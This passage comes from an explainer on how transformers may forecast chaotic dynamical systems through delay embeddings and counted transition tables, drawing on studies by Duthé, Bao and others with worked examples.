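Fewer readings often work, because the crossings usually make up a tiny part of the set. *On the Shroer-Sauer-Ott-Yorke predictability conjecture for time-delay embeddings* (Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak, 2021) proved that predicting from almost every state only takes more readings than the dimension. The proof covers systems whose long-run behaviour does not split into separate parts, and the paper gives a counterexample among systems where it does. The Hénon map settles on a fractal set of dimension about 1.26. The version of Takens' theorem for such sets needs more than 2.52 readings,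 so three, while the result for almost every state needs two, as in the formula above. A transformer whose predictions depend on fewer than 2d + 1 readings could therefore still be reconstructing the state.

### Attention as an adaptive delay embedding

An attention layer can build a delay embedding because it takes weighted sums of past readings. Duthé and colleagues call this embedding adaptive because the model learns the weights from data. In the nonlinear half of their study, they trained one-layer, single-head transformers, followed by a feed-forward network that supplies the nonlinear part of the prediction.

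Their first system was the Van der Pol oscillator,

ẍ − 0.5(1 − x²)ẋ + x = 0,

which settles into a steady cycle. When the models received both position and velocity, attention gave no real advantage. A feed-forward network that read only the present state had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷, and so did the transformers. The history mattered when the models received only the position.

| Model | Positions read | Mean squared error |
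|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1 | 0.025 |
| Polynomial regression | 5 | 0.0022 |
| Transformer without position codes, width 2 | 5 | 0.0018 |
| Transformer with position codes, width 1 | 5 | 0.00058 |
| Transformer with position codes, width 2 | 5 | 0.00002 |

Without position codes, the attention weights were nearly equal, so the layer averaged the five positions regardless of their order. With position codes, the weights depended on how old each reading was. The transformers without position codes are weaker than they appear in the table, because the fixed rule 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁, which repeats the latest change, would have an error of roughly 0.0003 on this cycle, well below theirs. Only the last model in the table clearly beats this rule.

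The second system shows that a model may fail to separate a system's states even when it has enough readings. The Chafee–Infante equation describes a quantity that reacts and diffuses along a line, and at the setting Duthé and colleagues used, its long-run states form a two-dimensional surface. The model read the quantity at one point on the line at five successive times, which is 2d + 1 for d = 2. When the model's activations had two numbers, the surface collapsed into a slightly thickened curve, and some training runs did worse than a network with no history. With three numbers, the model separated the states, and the third number was a function of the second. Duthé and colleagues argue that a width of two forces the model to unfold the surface and compress it in a single step.

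The third system is fluid flowing past a cylinder. The model received the velocity at one point but not the Reynolds number, which measures how strongly inertia outweighs viscosity and varied between flows. Its one-step predictions were good, but its activations for different flows overlapped. When Duthé and colleagues tried to reconstruct the whole velocity field from the activations, the error was about 70 times larger than for a model that received the Reynolds number as an input. Training on one-step predictions does not force a model to represent different systems separately, even if its context contains enough information to distinguish them.

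Like the spring models in the same study, these models could store each system's dynamics in their weights. They therefore show how attention can assemble a state, but not how a transformer learns a new system's dynamics. Regression on stacked observations also begins with a delay embedding, so we cannot infer from finding one what the transformer does next.

### A table of transitions

Counting is one possible next stage. For example, a chaotic flow might circle in a left lobe for a while, pass through a crossing region and then possibly enter a right lobe. This table gives made-up probabilities for each move in one step.

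| From | To left lobe | To crossing | To right lobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lobe | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Crossing | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Right lobe | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A transfer operator maps a probability distribution over states to the distribution one step later, and the table is a coarse version of it. If the system is certainly in the left lobe, the distribution is (1, 0, 0). One step later it is (0.8, 0.2, 0), and after two steps it is (0.72, 0.2, 0.08).

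After many steps the distribution settles at (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). This is the table's leading eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 1, and it gives the long-run share of time that the system spends in each region. The second eigenvector, (1, 0, −1), represents an excess of probability in the left lobe over the right. Its eigenvalue is 0.8, so the excess shrinks by a fifth at each step. After ten steps, the left lobe still has a probability of 0.454, against 0.346 for the right. Eigenvalues close to 1 are useful for forecasting because they indicate regions that the system rarely leaves.

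Ulam's method estimates such a table from data by dividing the state space into cells and counting the moves between them. Bao and colleagues applied it to the full state of each true system, using a clustering algorithm to choose the cells. With too few cells, the system appears to stay where it is most of the time, and with too many, the counts are too sparse, so they picked the number that maximised an entropy score for the table's rows.

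### Forecasting an unseen system

The transformer receives a coarser version of the data. Bao and colleagues divide each series by its average absolute value and sort the results into 100 bins, which the network treats like words. The network trains for 50,000 steps on windows of 512 values from one system. It outputs a probability for each bin rather than a single predicted number.

An experimenter can turn these probabilities into a table of transitions by sorting the model's forecasts by starting region and tallying where they place the next step. Bao and colleagues built such a table and compared its eigenvalues and eigenvectors with those of the true system's table. They concluded that the model first uses a delay embedding to find the set on which the unseen system moves, then identifies the long-lived regions of that set and uses them to forecast.

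Several measurements support the first part. The model's memory length, meaning how far back its forecasts depend on the series, grew linearly with the dimension of the unseen system. We would expect this from Takens' theorem if the dimension of the set the system settles on also grows linearly. Bao and colleagues found that it does for Lorenz-96, a ring of D interacting variables, as D goes from 5 to 25.

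The rank of the attention also grew with the unseen system's dimension. The rank here is the stable rank of the average product of the two layers' attention matrices, with the identity matrix first added to each to allow for the residual connections. It roughly counts the independent patterns of weights over the past in that product. Both results fit a delay embedding, but they would also fit a regression that stacks more readings when the system is more complex.

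The error on the unseen system fell roughly as 1/C, where C is the context length. Bao and colleagues show that counting would give this rate. If the context contains N visits to a region that can be followed by M regions, the log loss of the counted probabilities is about (M − 1)/(2N) higher than that of the true ones. In the three-region example, a context of 100 steps contains about 20 visits to the crossing region, so the extra loss for that row is 2/40 = 0.05, and doubling the context halves it.

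However, many other estimators, including least squares on past transitions, have about the same rate. The scaling is therefore evidence that the model estimates something from its context, but not that it does so by counting.

When Bao and colleagues retrained the model with longer windows, its loss on unseen systems soon levelled off. They attribute this to short patterns being enough to estimate the table. The loss also includes the unpredictability of the next bin, which no method can remove, so a small remaining gain from better counts would be hard to see.

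Across the pairs of systems, the model's error increased with the distance between the training system and the new system, with a rank correlation of 0.72. This is evidence against a pure counting procedure, whose accuracy should depend on the new system and the length of the context, not on the training system. The training system probably still influences the model's predictions. The correlation could also arise because unusual systems are both far from the others and harder to forecast.

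During training, the errors on the training system and the unseen system each went through a separate double descent, in which the error on held-out data falls, rises and then falls again. Early in training, there was a trade-off between the two errors. A model therefore does not learn to forecast other systems simply by fitting the training system better, and the procedure that researchers find may depend on when they stop training.

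### Can two layers count?

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a transformer with two layers of one head each can predict the next token from how often each token followed the last k tokens earlier in the sequence, for any k. A simpler version of the proof uses two heads in the first layer. At each position, one head encodes the latest k tokens, including the current one, and the other encodes the k tokens before the current one. Both codes weight the tokens by powers of three, which preserves their order. The second layer then finds the positions whose preceding k tokens match the latest k and averages the tokens at those positions, which gives their frequencies.

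Softmax attention suits this task because its weights, like frequencies, are non-negative and sum to one. The same constraint prevents a single head from fitting a lightly damped spring. Earlier constructions in *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) needed more heads or more layers as k increased, although work from that period also found a version with three layers of one head each.

Bao and colleagues' trained model cannot be using exactly this two-layer construction, which requires activations of 6S + 3 numbers for S possible tokens. That is 603 numbers for 100 bins, and the model's activations have only 256. The model's position scheme also lowers the attention score of distant tokens, so the more recent of two equally good matches gets more weight. *What One Cannot, Two Can* does not show that training finds the general circuit, because its result on gradient descent covers only a simplified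 model and k = 1.

The context also contains too little data for exact matching. Two successive readings can fall into 10,000 pairs of bins, but a context of 512 values contains only 511 pairs, so many pairs that occur will occur only once. The model presumably treats nearby bins as similar. That would bring it close to Farmer and Sidorowich's forecasting method, which Barański and colleagues describe. The method averages what followed all past stacks within a small distance of the present one. It looks up similar delay embeddings, and close matches become rare as the dimension rises. To forecast a high-dimensional system from 512 values, the model would have to use coarse regions or do something other than counting.

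### What a matching table shows

Agreement on the leading eigenvector is weak evidence by itself. In the three-region example, a model that ignored the present and always predicted (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) would have the right long-run distribution. So would a model that predicted no movement at all, if it started from that distribution. Botvinick-Greenhouse, Martin and Yang (2024) encountered the second problem in *Invariant Measures in Time-Delay Coordinates for Unique Dynamical System Identification*. They fitted a neural network to the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic flow with two lobes, using only the long-run distribution of the state as the target. The network converged to the identity map, which leaves every state where it is.

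Delay coordinates make the comparison much stronger. In the three-region example, the system spends 32% of its time on pairs of steps that stay in the left lobe, while the model that ignored the present would predict 16%. Botvinick-Greenhouse and colleagues prove that if two noise-free systems have the same long-run distribution over long enough stacks of readings, they are the same system up to a change of coordinates, for almost every choice of measurement. The later eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a transition table also help because they describe how fast probability moves between regions. In the example, the second eigenvalue is 0.8 for the true system and 0 for the model that ignored the present.

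As with the Kalman filter, even a perfect match would not identify the method, because any sufficiently accurate forecaster implies the correct table of transition probabilities. An integrator that had inferred the system's equations would imply the same table, although it works from rates of change, whereas counting needs no equation, derivative or time step. Bao and colleagues derived the table from the model's outputs, so it describes the model's behaviour but does not locate a table or a counting circuit in the activations.

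The two methods would be easier to tell apart by their errors. Suppose a context contains 20 visits to the crossing region, and by chance 12 of them lead to the left lobe instead of the expected eight. A counter would then predict the left lobe with a probability of 0.6, while an integrator that knew the equations would stay near 0.4. The methods would also differ on a context that never reached the right lobe, since a counter would have no row for that lobe in its transition table. An experimenter could check whether the model's table is closer to the counts from its context than to the true probabilities.

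The design may also favour counting. The network reads bins as separate symbols, so it has to learn that bin 50 lies next to bin 51 before it can do arithmetic on them. It is trained to predict probabilities over those symbols, and its two layers leave little room for an iterative regression. Bao and colleagues chose bins partly because they are easier to interpret and connect the work to studies of language models. Von Oswald and colleagues' deeper transformers read real numbers, and their behaviour looked much more like regression. Training deeper models on the same chaotic series, with unbinned inputs, would show whether the network counts because the series are chaotic or because of how the data were presented.
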